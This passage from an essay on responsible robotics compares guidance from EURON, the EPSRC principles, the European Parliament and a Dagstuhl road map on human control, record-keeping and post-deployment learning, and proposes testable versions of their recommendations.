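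Araiza-Illan and colleagues also explain why a less accurate robot can be safer. One hypothetical system for telling a robot where it is works 99% of the time but never detects its failures. Another works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures. Over 1,000 trips, the first system would have 10 undetected failures. The second would fail 100 times but detect all but one of those failures. On the other 99 trips, the robot would have to stop or ask for help, which its owner might find very annoying. The researchers complain that academic journals and conferences are much more likely to reward the first system.

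Their advice on predictability is more doubtful. They define a predictable robot as one that does what its user or observer expects, and suggest that robots adapt to individual users to become more predictable over time. But a robot that adapts to one person can surprise another. After four months, the owner of the hot-drink robot expected it to come round the sofa quickly, but her neighbour, who was kneeling on the carpet for the first time, did not expect this. A robot in a shared space should perhaps behave as a stranger would expect, even if its owner would like it to hurry. Araiza-Illan and colleagues note that users in warehouses typically prefer robots that keep to fixed paths and stop for obstacles, even when the robots could plan a way round them.

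### Where the recommendations differ

The table compares four of the documents on control, records and learning.

| Document | Who decides or answers | What the robot should allow | What people should record | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURON, 2006 | Operators can limit the robot's autonomy | Limits on autonomy; protection against misuse | The robot's behaviour; its identification number | A source of unpredictable behaviour, with no separate rule |
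| EPSRC principles, 2010 | One or more people are always responsible | Switching off, for example to protect privacy | Who is responsible for the robot | Designers should think ahead; owners may have to supervise users |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Humans keep control at all times | Kill switches; undoing actions where possible | Every transaction and the logic of decisions | The trainer's responsibility grows with the training |
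| Dagstuhl road map, 2025 | Different people answer for each phase of the robot's life | Questions about its behaviour; enough predictability for each user | Tests, expected and emerging functions, and changes | Somebody answers for every change |

All four keep responsibility with people, at least for now. The Parliament's demand for control at all times is the broadest and the hardest to meet. EURON's version is more modest and seems better, because an owner can limit where and how fast a robot drives without having to watch it. The Dagstuhl road map deals best with learning, since it covers changes after the maker has finished testing. But its rule suits updates better than nightly learning, because a named manager can approve one update for 10,000 robots, while nobody can meaningfully approve 10,000 different sets of weights every morning. For nightly learning, the maker would instead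 have to approve limits on what the robots may learn and check that they stay within them.

### Whether the guidance has had any effect

Critics can fairly call much of this guidance vague, voluntary and hard to test, though experts have made some use of it. Boden and colleagues report that BS 8611 incorporates the EPSRC principles and that a 2015 paper on research priorities for artificial intelligence cites them. This shows that other experts read the principles, but it doesn't show that any company changed how it built its robots.

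Some recommendations have since become law in part. EURON proposed recorders in 2006, and from January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will require some learning machines to record safety decisions. Human oversight is also now part of European law. The guidance may have helped, but lawmakers had other reasons to adopt these ideas, including the example of aircraft recorders and accidents such as the one in Tempe. Europe has not adopted the proposals for a general register of household robots or for electronic persons.

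The recommendations are weakest on testing. Nearly two decades after EURON's roadmap, Araiza-Illan and colleagues list indicators of progress in responsible robotics among the gaps that researchers and standards committees still need to fill. Many recommendations could be made testable with a little work, though somebody would have to choose the numbers. The tests below are only illustrations.

| Recommendation | A version that someone could test |
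|---|---|
| Operators can limit autonomy | A first-time user can confine the robot to the kitchen within 30 seconds, and the limit survives a restart and an update |
| People can find out who is responsible | Someone who has only the number on the robot can reach its maker or owner within a day |
| Users can undo actions | The robot asks before each of 20 listed actions that it cannot reverse |
| Somebody answers for every change | For any trip in the past month, the maker can identify the weights in use and who approved them or the limits on their learning |

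A robot could pass all four tests and still scald somebody, because they check whether people can control the robot and trace its actions, not whether its detector works. But a maker whose robot failed them could no longer claim to follow the guidance merely by mentioning human control in its brochure.

Contracts can also give voluntary guidance force. A care service that buys 200 robots can refuse any model that fails these tests, and the Parliament's code already calls for research funders to request a risk assessment with each proposal. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest simpler and cheaper insurance for responsibly produced robots, but insurers would first need a reliable way to identify them.
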